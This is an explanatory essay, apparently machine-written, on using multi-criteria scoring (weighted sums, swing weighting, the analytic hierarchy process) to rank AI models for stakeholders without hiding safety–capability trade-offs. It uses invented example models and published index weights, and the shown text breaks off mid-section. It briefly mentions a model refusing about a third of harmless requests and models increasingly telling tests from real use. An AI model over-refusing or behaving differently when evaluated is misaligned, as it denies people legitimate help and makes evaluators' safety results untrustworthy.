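# Can multi-criteria scoring judge AI models for different stakeholders without hiding trade-offs between safety and capability?

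## Scoring AI models on several criteria for different stakeholders

Multi-criteria decision making (MCDM) is a family of methods for comparing options that are each better in some respects and worse in others. It belongs to operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions, and is used in business, government and medicine. An analyst lists the options, scores each one on every relevant criterion, and asks stakeholders how much each criterion matters to them, which sets its weight. The analyst then combines the scores and weights into a ranking or a shortlist. British civil servants usually call it multi-criteria decision analysis, or MCDA.

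Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, present a choice of this kind. One model may write better code than another but be easier to talk into helping with a cyberattack. A software firm and a safety regulator can accept the same test results and still disagree about which model is better. The question is whether the main MCDM methods can give each of them an assessment that fits their priorities without a good total score hiding a serious weakness.

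### What an evaluation of a frontier model contains

Developers usually publish their test results in a long document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, is more than 200 pages long. It covers seven areas: the company's own thresholds for catastrophic risk, cyber capabilities, safeguards against harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. The results are reported in units that have little in common.

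| What Anthropic measured | Result | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA v2) | a rating of 1853 | higher |
| Very long engineering tasks (FrontierSWE v2) | 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 | higher |
| Safe responses to single harmful requests, without a system prompt | 94.67% | higher |
| Refusals of harmless requests, on the consumer website | 0.34% | lower |
| Apparent wellbeing in simulated conversations | 6.83 on a scale from 1 to 10 | higher |
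| Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment | "low" | lower |

These results can't be added together as they stand, and even results in the same unit may not be comparable. For example, Anthropic grades long conversations against a different rubric for each area of risk, and warns readers not to compare the percentages across areas.

Better results on one criterion can also come with worse results on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports testing the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the commercial product's extra safeguards. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless security work and with "dual-use" work, which serves both defenders and attackers. It also refused malicious requests least often. A security team would welcome the help with security work, but anyone worried about misuse would look first at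 the refusals.

Caution can also make a model less useful. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 models. A small version of Claude 3.5 scored 99.3 out of 100 for safety alignment, meaning it almost always refused harmful requests, but it also refused about one in three harmless ones.

All of these figures are estimates, and some are less reliable than they look. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading models as "jagged", excellent on some hard tasks and poor on some easy ones, so an average can mislead about any particular task. It also reports that safety testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If a safety score is wrong for that reason, combining it with other scores will not correct the error.

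### Why people want the results condensed

Buyers have the simplest reason to score models, since there are too many to read about. *HugSelect* (2026) describes a selection tool for a collection of 71,274 models, many of them variants of one another. The user describes what the application needs, and the tool turns that description into a weight for each criterion. It then ranks the models and shows how much each criterion contributed to each model's total, so that someone can audit the result.

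Many buyers rely instead on a composite index, a published single number or grade that combines several measures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, gives that model 65 on its Intelligence Index, the highest score of 74 models. The same page lists the model's average cost per index task as $26.54, the highest of 73 models, and its average time as 44.1 minutes, the second slowest. A buyer who looks only at the score could choose the most expensive model on the list without knowing it. The page shows cost and time beside the index, not as part of it, but the index does merge results from different tests of ability into one figure.

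Public bodies already rank roads, sites and policies by scoring them on several criteria, and have to defend their choices afterwards. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, guidance on the UK government's website, says the method's most important attraction is that analysts can check how the preferred option changes when the relative importance of the criteria changes. Where public money is at stake, the government lets officials use the method to narrow a long list of options, but they must then use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

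Regulators and legislators also work under time pressure. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Policymakers therefore have good reason to want a summary of the current evidence that includes its weaknesses.

A single default ranking is unlikely to serve all of these readers. Deniz and colleagues recalculated their results for six uses, including healthcare, coding assistance and content moderation, changing only the weight given to each area of testing. Four different models came first across the six uses, so reasonable differences in priorities can change which model ranks highest. The researchers chose the weights themselves, drawing on regulatory and operational guidelines, so the weights may not match what hospitals or software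 firms want.

### From test results to a performance table

A criterion is a dimension on which an assessor scores the models, such as capability or honesty. The performance table shows these scores before anyone combines them, with models as rows and criteria as columns.

Each row has to stand for a model together with its safeguards. Combining one version's capability score with another version's safety score would describe a product that nobody can obtain. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical model weights (the network's learned numbers, not the weights used in MCDM) but different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos, which has the looser safeguards, and 55.8% for Fable, with a standard error of up to two points on each score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced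 the next generation, which also has one underlying model and two levels of protection.

Normalisation means converting scores in different units to a common scale. Some steps are mechanical. Deniz and colleagues put all their measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and, where a high number meant more bias, subtracted it from 1 so that higher was always better. Other steps require someone to judge how much an improvement is worth. In a worked example from the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a crisis centre wants a system that can handle more calls. Going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10, because by then the centre has most of the capacity it needs.

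Scores also depend on how the ends of the scale are set. An assessor can fix them in advance, or give 0 to the worst model in the table and 100 to the best. With the second method, adding a model can shift the scores of models that have not changed. This is one way to get rank reversal, where adding, removing or replacing one model changes the order of two others.

A weight is a number that sets how much a criterion counts. Analysts usually scale the weights so that they add up to 1. The meaning of a weight depends on the method. In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another, while in outranking a weight acts more like a number of votes. Scores and weights should come from different people. The Government Analysis Function wants scores to rest on objective evidence or, failing that, on the judgement of subject experts. It takes the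 weights from "decision stakeholders", the people whose preferences the analysis is meant to represent.

Compensation means letting a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. This may suit a buyer who will put up with slightly weaker writing in return for much better code. It is harder to accept when a model scores low on refusing requests for help with weapons.

Some models can be compared without weighting the criteria. One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other model in the set dominates it. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), which treats the choice of a language model as a multi-criteria problem, follows the standard practice of removing dominated models before using weights to compare the rest. The Government Analysis Function cautions that if cost is not among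 the criteria, a dominated option may still be worth keeping because it may be much cheaper.

### Three models and three stakeholders

The same example illustrates all the methods. Three hypothetical models, P, Q and R, have invented scores from 0 to 100 on three criteria, and higher scores are better. Capability measures how well a model carries out the tasks people give it, safeguards measures how well it resists misuse, and honesty measures how reliably it avoids misleading its users.

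| Model | Capability | Safeguards | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Q | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| R | 79 | 58 | 64 |

P has the highest capability and the weakest safeguards and honesty. Q has the lowest capability and is the best on the other two criteria, while R falls between them on all three. In any pair, each model scores higher than the other on at least one criterion, so all three are Pareto-efficient and the table alone is not enough to determine which is best.

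Three stakeholders want an answer, and they attach different weights to the criteria.

| Stakeholder | Capability | Safeguards | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Public agency | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Safety regulator | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

These weights, like the scores, are invented, and they are caricatures. A real software firm that sold to hospitals might care about safeguards far more than this one does. The example needs three sets of priorities that people could defend in public and that differ enough to matter.

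### Two tests for an assessment

An assessment is stakeholder-specific if different legitimate priorities can change its result in a traceable way. The result need not change every time. If one model dominated all the others, the firm, the agency and the regulator ought to agree on it. A change is traceable if a reader can follow how different priorities led to a different result. A service that asked each customer a few questions and named a model without explaining the choice would not meet this definition, even though it would give different people different answers.

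An assessment hides a trade-off unless it shows which criteria the preferred model loses on, by how much, and what exchange rate the assessor accepted. Suppose a consultant recommends P, which scores 20 points higher than Q on capability, but 40 lower on safeguards and 10 lower on honesty. The performance table shows these differences but not the exchange rate, which is the number of points on one criterion that the consultant would give up for a point on another. Without the rate, a client cannot tell whether the consultant weighed the weaker safeguards and accepted them or barely considered them.

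An assessment can show trade-offs or adapt to different stakeholders without doing both. A league table that prints every score and its single set of weights makes the trade-offs visible, but the regulator and the firm get the same ranking. If a website lets visitors set their priorities with sliders but displays only the resulting order, each visitor gets a ranking based on their own priorities but can't see the trade-offs behind it.

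### Four positions

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, lists techniques including direct reading of a performance table, linear additive models (weighted sums), the analytic hierarchy process and outranking. Each has defenders as a way to assess AI models.

- Supporters of the weighted sum would multiply each score by its weight and add up the results, because this states the exchange rate between safety and capability as an explicit number that anyone can dispute.
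- Supporters of the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) would derive the weights from comparisons of two criteria at a time, on the 1-to-9 scale that *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses, because people find it easier to judge how many times more important one thing is than another than to produce a full set of weights at once.
- Supporters of outranking would hold one model at least as good as another only if enough weighted criteria support the claim and none objects too strongly, because a grave weakness in safety should not disappear behind strength elsewhere.
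- Supporters of separate reporting would publish the safety and capability results side by side without combining them, because the decision about what to give up belongs to the reader.

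## The case for a weighted sum

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, two American decision analysts, wrote the standard account of the weighted sum in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The theory now goes by the name of multi-attribute value theory, and its "attributes" are what other writers call criteria. In its simplest form, the value of a model a is

V(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, vᵢ(a) is the value of model a's performance on that criterion, and Σ means adding up over all the criteria. Each function vᵢ converts a raw result into a value. Equal improvements in the raw result can differ in value, as at the crisis centre, where the first 20 extra calls an hour were worth far more than the last 20. In the example of P, Q and R, the scores already count as values, so an extra point on a criterion is worth the same anywhere on its scale.

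Besides making exchange rates explicit, the theory gives a precise answer to the question of when adding scores is legitimate.

### When scores can be added

The main condition for a weighted sum is mutual preferential independence. How much of one criterion a stakeholder would give up for more of another must not depend on the remaining criteria, as long as both models score the same on them. For example, if the public agency would give up one safeguards point for one capability point when both models score 60 on honesty, it must accept the same swap when both score 90.

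If there are at least three criteria and the condition holds for every pair, some additive formula must reproduce the stakeholder's order of preference, given some technical assumptions, such as that preferences have no sudden jumps. With only two criteria, there is no third to hold fixed, so a stricter condition on the trade-offs must replace this one.

The totals can show how much better one model is, and not just which is better, only if the value of an improvement on one criterion doesn't depend on how the model does on the others. Decision analysts call this further condition difference independence.

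Both conditions concern a stakeholder's preferences, so they can hold even when capability and safeguards scores are correlated across models. They fail when a stakeholder cares more about safeguards in a very capable model than in a weak one, as a stakeholder reasonably may. An analyst can check by asking the stakeholder the same trade-off question at several levels of the remaining criteria. If the answers differ, the analyst should redefine the criteria or use a formula that lets them interact.

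### Totals and exchange rates

For the software firm, P's total is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 77. The same arithmetic gives the other totals.

| Stakeholder | P | Q | R | Safeguards points worth one capability point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 77 | 72 | 73.3 | 3.5 |
| Public agency | 64 | 74 | 67.6 | 1 |
| Safety regulator | 51 | 76 | 61.9 | about 0.17 |

The firm should choose P, while the agency and the regulator should choose Q. The last column is the weight on capability divided by the weight on safeguards. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) calls this kind of figure a value trade-off, which is how much someone must gain on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another. Keeney lists twelve common mistakes in setting these trade-offs, so an explicit trade-off may still be a bad one, but anyone can see it and object to it.

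The firm would give up 3.5 points of safeguards for one point of capability, a rate that is open to objection. At that rate, P would still come first if its safeguards score fell from 40 to 22. The firm's managers may be comfortable with that. If they are not, they should change the weights or stop treating every safeguards point as equally valuable.

The weights also show that the three stakeholders disagree only about how much capability is worth relative to safeguards and honesty. All of them count a safeguards point as worth two honesty points (0.2 against 0.1, 0.4 against 0.2, and 0.6 against 0.3), so a mediator could leave the balance between those two criteria alone.

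The formula also divides the difference between any two models' total scores into one part per criterion. For P and Q, each part is the gap between their scores on that criterion multiplied by its weight, as shown below.

| Stakeholder | From capability | From safeguards | From honesty | P's lead over Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | +14 | −8 | −1 | +5 |
| Public agency | +8 | −16 | −2 | −10 |
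| Safety regulator | +2 | −24 | −3 | −25 |

A firm that published its row, along with the scores and weights, would not be hiding a trade-off.

### Why "importance" is not enough

All this depends on people giving sensible weights. If they are asked how important each criterion is, their answers have no definite meaning unless they know the range of scores at stake. Even if a regulator thinks honesty matters enormously, it should have almost no effect on the choice when all the available models score within a point of each other on it.

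Suppose the agency tells an analyst that capability and safeguards are equally important. If the analyst applies equal weights to the original scores, one point of capability is worth one point of safeguards. But many analysts first rescale each set of scores so that the worst model in the table gets 0 and the best gets 100. The capability scores span only 20 points, from 70 to 90, so each original point becomes 5. The safeguards scores span 40 points, from 40 to 80, so each original point becomes 2.5. With equal weights, one original point of capability is now worth two of safeguards, even though the agency's priorities haven't changed.

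Stretching the scores can change the winner. A buyer who weights capability at 0.6, safeguards at 0.3 and honesty at 0.1 would choose Q on the original scores, by 73 to 72, but P on the stretched scores, by 60 to 40.

Swing weighting avoids the problem by asking about specific improvements. With the public agency, it would go like this:

1. The analyst describes an imaginary model that has the worst score in the table on every criterion: 70 for capability, 40 for safeguards and 60 for honesty.
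2. The agency chooses which one of these scores it would most like to raise to the best in the table. It picks safeguards, from 40 to 80, and the analyst gives that swing 100 points.
3. The agency compares the other swings with this one. Raising capability from 70 to 90 is worth half as much, so it gets 50 points. Raising honesty from 60 to 70 is worth an eighth as much and gets 12.5.
4. The analyst divides each number by their total, 162.5. This gives weights of 0.308 for capability, 0.615 for safeguards and 0.077 for honesty, to use with the stretched scores.
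5. To get weights for the original scores, the analyst divides each swing's points by its length. Capability gets 50/20 = 2.5 per point, safeguards 100/40 = 2.5, and honesty 12.5/10 = 1.25. Scaled to add up to 1, these are the agency's familiar weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The agency therefore gives safeguards twice the weight of capability on one scale and the same weight on the other. Both sets of weights describe the same preferences and rank the models in the order Q, R, P. Saying that the agency "puts safety first" or "balances safety and capability" means little without stating the scale.

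Experiments suggest that people do not reliably make this adjustment on their own. Fischer (1995) compared several ways of eliciting weights and found that when people rated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range of outcomes. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* describes experiments with two other methods, in which people adjusted their weights, but by less than the theory requires. The shortfall was smaller when a regression procedure inferred the weights statistically than when people stated ratios directly. Parnell and Trainor (2009), who work on the design of complex systems, report that many analysts unfamiliar with the mathematics also set weights by importance alone. They developed a "swing weight matrix" to help analysts account for both importance and range.

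The experiments in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) suggest a more charitable reading of the evidence, which is that people judging importance already have a plausible range in mind and do not change their weights merely because the list of options changes. This is reasonable for someone buying a house, who has a fair idea of what houses cost. It is much less reassuring for AI models, because few people know what a normal safeguards score is, and the normal range can change with each generation of models.

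The practical remedy is to fix the two ends of each scale in advance, describe them in words, and ask how much the swing between them matters. This also helps with rank reversal. Zalkind (2008), in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, treats it as a problem that value models with swing weights do not have.

### A good model that no weights can select

R comes second for all three stakeholders. No set of weights can put it first, including weights between the firm's and the agency's.

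This is because R scores lower on every criterion than a hypothetical model exactly halfway between P and Q. That model would score 80 for capability, 60 for safeguards and 65 for honesty, while R scores 79, 58 and 64. Whatever the weights, the halfway model's total is the average of P's and Q's totals, and R's total is below it. At least one of P and Q must match or exceed that average, so at least one always beats R.

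R always falls slightly short of that average, by at most 2 points. The shortfall is 1.2 points with the firm's weights, 1.4 with the agency's and 1.6 with the regulator's. If a stakeholder is nearly indifferent between P and Q, R drops to last place.

R is still Pareto-efficient, because the halfway model that would dominate it isn't available. Optimisation researchers call an option like R "unsupported". If a buyer's job requires at least 75 for capability and company policy requires at least 50 for safeguards, R is the only one of the three that qualifies. Yet on a website with sliders for the weights, no setting would put R at the top for that buyer.

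A supporter of the weighted sum would reply that the functions vᵢ exist to reflect the fact that this buyer does not value every point equally. Suppose the agency decided that capability below 75 was nearly useless to it and that safeguards below 50 were dangerous. It might then value capability scores of 90, 79 and 70 at 95, 90 and 50, and safeguards scores of 80, 58 and 40 at 90, 75 and 20. With the agency's usual weights, and honesty valued as before, R would get 78.8, Q 70 and P 58.

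The reply is correct, but it depends heavily on working out a curve for every criterion, a step that takes much longer than choosing weights and that many scoring schemes skip. An assessor who just adds up benchmark percentages has assumed that every curve is a straight line, and has ruled out models like R without deciding to.

### A weighted sum in daily use

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted sum. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes the company's rankings as closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four categories, each weighted at 25%. Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of every evaluation. One evaluation, AA-Omniscience, contributes two scores.

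| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight | Improvement worth one index point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | long business projects | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business software | 5% | 20 percentage points |
| | GDP.pdf | reasoning over long professional documents | 5% | 20 percentage points |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% | 6.7 percentage points |
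| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | technical work on a command line | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research workflows | 15% | 6.7 percentage points |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | research-level physics | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | share of factual questions answered correctly | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 1 minus the hallucination rate | 5% | 20 percentage points |
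| | HLE-Diamond | expert-level reasoning and knowledge | 10% | 10 percentage points |

The last column, calculated from the weights and scales, gives the exchange rates. One point on FrontierCode is worth 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or 3 points on GDP.pdf. A software company that never works with long documents should reject the second rate, but the company can at least see what that rate is.

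AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its results are Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts each rating with the formula clamp((Elo − 500)/2000), where "clamp" raises results below 0 to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. An extra 100 Elo points therefore add 0.05 to the converted score. Because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, this raises the index by 0.75 points, the same as a gain of 5 percentage points on FrontierCode or 7.5 on HLE-Diamond.

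The number 2000 in that formula affects the index as much as the weight does. If the company had divided by 1000 instead, the same 100 Elo points would have moved the index by 1.5 points, and the published weight would still have been 15%. The agency had the same problem with "equally important", but this index is already in use. Because of the clamp, a model gains nothing by rising above 2500 and loses nothing more by falling below 500, though no leading model is close to either limit. At the launch of version 5.0 in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top rating of 1812, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which would earn 9.8 of the 15 index points. The company says it may change the reference numbers as models improve.

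The index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination, a narrow kind of honesty, a weight of 5%. A new version of a model could therefore answer 5 percentage points more questions correctly, have a hallucination rate 10 points higher, and keep the same index score. That may suit a programmer who can find errors by running the code. A hospital might prefer a model with lower accuracy and a lower hallucination rate, and it could swap the two weights in its own calculation.

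AutomationBench-AA has a stricter scoring rule. Its 657 tasks contain objectives for the model to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. A model that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task, however many objectives it completed. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed.

A guardrail violation reduces a model's score on that task to zero, but because that zero is then averaged with other scores, the model can make up the loss almost anywhere else in the index. Suppose a model breaks a guardrail in a tenth of the AutomationBench-AA tasks, all of which it would otherwise have completed perfectly. It loses 10 percentage points on that benchmark but only 0.5 points on the index, a small loss that it could recover with 3.3 more percentage points on FrontierCode or 67 more Elo points on AA-Briefcase.

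### How the exchange rates have changed

Artificial Analysis has changed the category weights three times since January 2026.

| Version | When it came out | Agents (now knowledge work) | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | October and November 2026 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

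The return to equal weights did not restore the January index, because the company had replaced many of the tests and moved some between categories. Individual rates also changed considerably. Terminal-Bench counted for 16% and CritPt for 6% in version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a point on Terminal-Bench was worth about 2.7 points on CritPt. The two have counted equally since September. But the rate between accuracy and non-hallucination has stayed at two to one since June, although their combined weight rose from 12% to 15%.

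A new version of an index can change a model's score substantially. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 an index score of 63 in August and 51 in September under version 4.3. New tests and new weights both contributed to the fall, but a customer who compared the two scores might have thought the model had got worse.

When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had changed the index to resemble real work more closely, remove a test that had become too easy for the best models, and protect against gaming. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 40% in 4.2 and 60% in 5.0.

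These are good reasons, but they mix the value of an improvement with the quality of the evidence for it. In value theory, a weight expresses only how much an improvement is worth to someone. If a test gets a higher weight because developers can't train on its answers, part of that weight reflects how trustworthy the test is. It makes sense to rely more on better evidence, but the resulting exchange rate no longer describes anybody's preferences. A stakeholder who wanted to adjust the weights would have to work out how much of each one reflects value and how much reflects trust in the test.

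### A capability index, and why its makers defend it

The Intelligence Index barely measures safety. None of its nine evaluations tests whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, resists attempts to talk it out of refusing, or behaves as its developer intends, so a buyer who chooses on the index alone gives these safeguards zero weight. The closest it comes to measuring safety is non-hallucination, which counts for 5%, and the guardrails in a test that counts for another 5%. In the example, the index could fill in the capability column and little else.

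Artificial Analysis presents the index only as a synthesis of "language model intelligence" and accepts that it may not apply directly to every use case. It is confident, however, that the index is more useful for comparing language models than "any other metric in existence today". In the August announcement, it identified developers as the intended audience and promised to keep the index "the most useful synthesis metric" for them.

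The defence is reasonable for developers. A developer choosing among dozens of models will use some summary, even if it is only a vague impression or a competitor's advertisement, and a weighted average with published weights is better than either. The defence is much weaker for a regulator, who needs to know about things the index does not measure.

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Safety Index, announced in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The company charts the results against the Intelligence Index instead of adding them to it. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests, so the Safety Index uses a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Anyone who wants to keep safety separate from capability must therefore still decide how much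 usefulness to give up for caution within the safety score.

### Does a total hide its parts?

The most common complaint about a weighted sum is that the total hides the scores that went into it. For example, when version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a total of 58 but came first in only three of the nine evaluations. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a total of only 46. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 under version 4.3, although Fable was better at the business projects in AA-Briefcase and Astra was better on the command line.

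Supporters answer that the assessor can publish the weights and component scores beside the total, so that readers can work out how much each evaluation contributes. In October, for example, Opus 5.5 was 12 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its lead of 59% to 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for 3.75 of those points, its lead of 68% to 37% on HLE-Diamond for 3.1, and its lead of 61% to 45% on CritPt for 1.6. The rest comes from the other evaluations, minus whatever Kimi gained on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A company that mainly needs command-line work can see that most of Opus's lead comes from research science, physics and exam questions.

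Outsiders already use the published parts in this way. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, has added a profile to each model in his online gallery that shows its results in the four categories alongside the official total. He warns readers not to use the profile to reconstruct the total. An exact reconstruction may be difficult even with the official formula, because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model. Most of the index now rests on private material, so readers can see how a model scored but not everything it had to answer.

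Publishing the component scores also lets people substitute their own weights, though few will do so unless someone builds a tool for it. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* advertises a recommender that tailors its suggestions to a user's priorities across intelligence, speed and cost. Those criteria don't include safety, so a safety regulator could not use the recommender to express its main priorities.

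The reply therefore answers the charge of hiding trade-offs, provided the assessor publishes the scales as well as the scores and weights. It does not answer the objection that some trade-offs are unacceptable even when disclosed. The firm's report could prominently show P's score of 40 for safeguards and the rate of 3.5 to 1, and still recommend P. A supporter of the weighted sum would say that the firm is entitled to make that decision and that anyone else may criticise it.

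## The case for the analytic hierarchy process

A weighted sum needs weights, and few people can say offhand that capability should count for 0.4 and honesty for 0.2. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty in the 1970s, instead derives weights by asking people to compare two criteria at a time. It also measures how far their answers contradict one another. Weights that people state directly have no such check, because any weights that add up to 1 are acceptable, however little thought went into them.

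### Comparing two things at a time

Many things that matter to people have no unit of measurement. Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, gives love and political clout as examples. He argues that people can still take two items, treat the smaller as the unit, and judge how many times larger the other is. Considering only one pair and one property at a time lets them concentrate on that judgement.

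There is some evidence that this works. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe an audience of about 30 people who estimated how much Americans consume of seven kinds of drink. The audience agreed on a comparison for each pair of drinks, and the method turned the comparisons into shares of the total. The estimates were 17.7% for coffee and 32.7% for water, compared with 18% and 33% in official statistics. The largest relative error was for wine, estimated at 1.9% when the official figure was 1%. Vargas did the same for the populations of seven Spanish cities and got 42.9% for Madrid, compared with a true share of 43.4%.

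Defenders of the method chose these examples, and both questions had right answers that the participants partly knew. Saaty and colleagues accept that validation is much harder when judgements depend on feelings alone and all the criteria are intangible. The importance of safeguards relative to honesty is a judgement of this kind, and the public agency could not check its answer against official statistics.

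### From comparisons to weights

The hierarchy has a goal at the top, criteria below it and the options at the bottom. Saaty's main example is a family choosing one of three houses, with eight criteria that include size, neighbourhood and financing. The family first compares the criteria in pairs, then compares the houses in pairs on each criterion. This takes 28 comparisons of criteria and 24 of houses (three per criterion), or 52 judgements in total. When there are many options, people can instead compare grades such as "excellent" and "average" once, then grade each option.

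The agency already has scores for P, Q and R, so it only has to compare the criteria. For each pair, an analyst asks which criterion is more important to the goal and by how much. An answer of 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely, with even numbers for answers in between. The agency judges capability and safeguards to be equally important, and each to be twice as important as honesty.

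| | Capability | Safeguards | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Honesty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each number is the importance of the criterion in that row divided by the importance of the criterion in that column. Mathematicians call this a reciprocal matrix, because the number for honesty over capability (1/2) has to be the reciprocal of the number for capability over honesty (2). The agency gave only three answers. Of the other six entries, three are the reciprocals of those answers and three compare a criterion with itself.

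The three answers are perfectly consistent, so any column gives the weights. The first column contains 1, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 2.5. Dividing each number by 2.5 gives the agency's usual weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

When the answers conflict, the columns give different weights, and the analyst needs a compromise. Saaty used the principal eigenvector, which is the set of weights w that satisfies

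Aw = λₘₐₓw

where A is the matrix and λₘₐₓ is its largest eigenvalue. In practice, the analyst multiplies each entry in a row by the weight of the criterion in that column and adds up the results. The sum for every row must be the same multiple, λₘₐₓ, of that row's own weight. For the agency's capability row, the sum is 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2, which is three times 0.4. The other rows also give a multiple of three. With n criteria, the multiple is exactly n if the answers are consistent and larger than n if they are not.

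The geometric mean is a simpler compromise. The analyst multiplies the entries in each row, takes the nth root, and scales the results to add up to 1. This always gives the same weights as the eigenvector when there are three criteria, but with four or more the weights can differ if the answers conflict. Saaty preferred the eigenvector because it also reflects indirect comparisons. For example, if capability matters more than safeguards, and safeguards matter more than honesty, those two answers are also evidence of how capability compares with honesty.

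The 1-to-9 scale limits the preferences stakeholders can express. The safety regulator's weights fit it exactly, with answers of 6, 3 and 2. The software firm would need to answer 3.5 for capability over safeguards, and rounding this to 4 changes its weights from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.72, 0.19 and 0.10. With three criteria, no weight can exceed 9/11, or about 0.82, so a stakeholder who cared almost only about safeguards could not express that.

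### Measuring inconsistency

Suppose the agency changes one answer and says that safeguards are four times as important as honesty. It still says that capability is twice as important as honesty and that capability and safeguards are equal. The last two answers imply that safeguards are twice as important as honesty, which contradicts the first.

The entries in the three rows now multiply to 2, 4 and 1/8, and their cube roots are 1.26, 1.59 and 0.5. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives weights of about 0.38 for capability, 0.47 for safeguards and 0.15 for honesty. The largest eigenvalue, λₘₐₓ, is 3.054. Saaty's consistency index is (λₘₐₓ − n)/(n − 1), where n is the number of criteria, which here gives 0.027. The consistency ratio divides this index by the average index for matrices of the same size filled with random answers, about 0.58 for three criteria. The agency's ratio is 0.046.

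Saaty accepts a ratio of about 0.1 or less and advises trying to improve the judgements if it is higher. By that rule, the agency's contradiction is small enough to accept. An answer of 5 for safeguards over honesty would also have been acceptable, with a ratio of 0.08, but an answer of 6 would have raised the ratio to 0.12, which is over the limit.

But a small consistency ratio can still leave the exchange rate between safety and capability very uncertain. If the agency was wrong to call capability only twice as important as honesty, then a capability point is worth one safeguards point. If it was wrong to call capability and safeguards equal, then a capability point is worth only half a safeguards point. AHP's compromise is 0.79, a rate the agency never chose. An analyst who saw the contradiction could ask the agency which answer was wrong, but one who looked only at the consistency ratio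 would have no reason to.

People also find it harder to be consistent than the method's reputation for ease suggests. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* reports on pairs of law students who, after training by a specialist, set and compared their own criteria for legal questions. The researchers had to discard 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. Even Saaty's house example breaks his limit of 0.1 for the consistency ratio. The family's comparison of the eight criteria has a ratio of 0.169, and four of its eight comparisons of the houses are also above the limit.

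### What number should "more important" stand for?

The agency answered with numbers, but people often answer in words, which someone then has to convert to numbers. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, found that the choice of numbers can change the ranking of the items.

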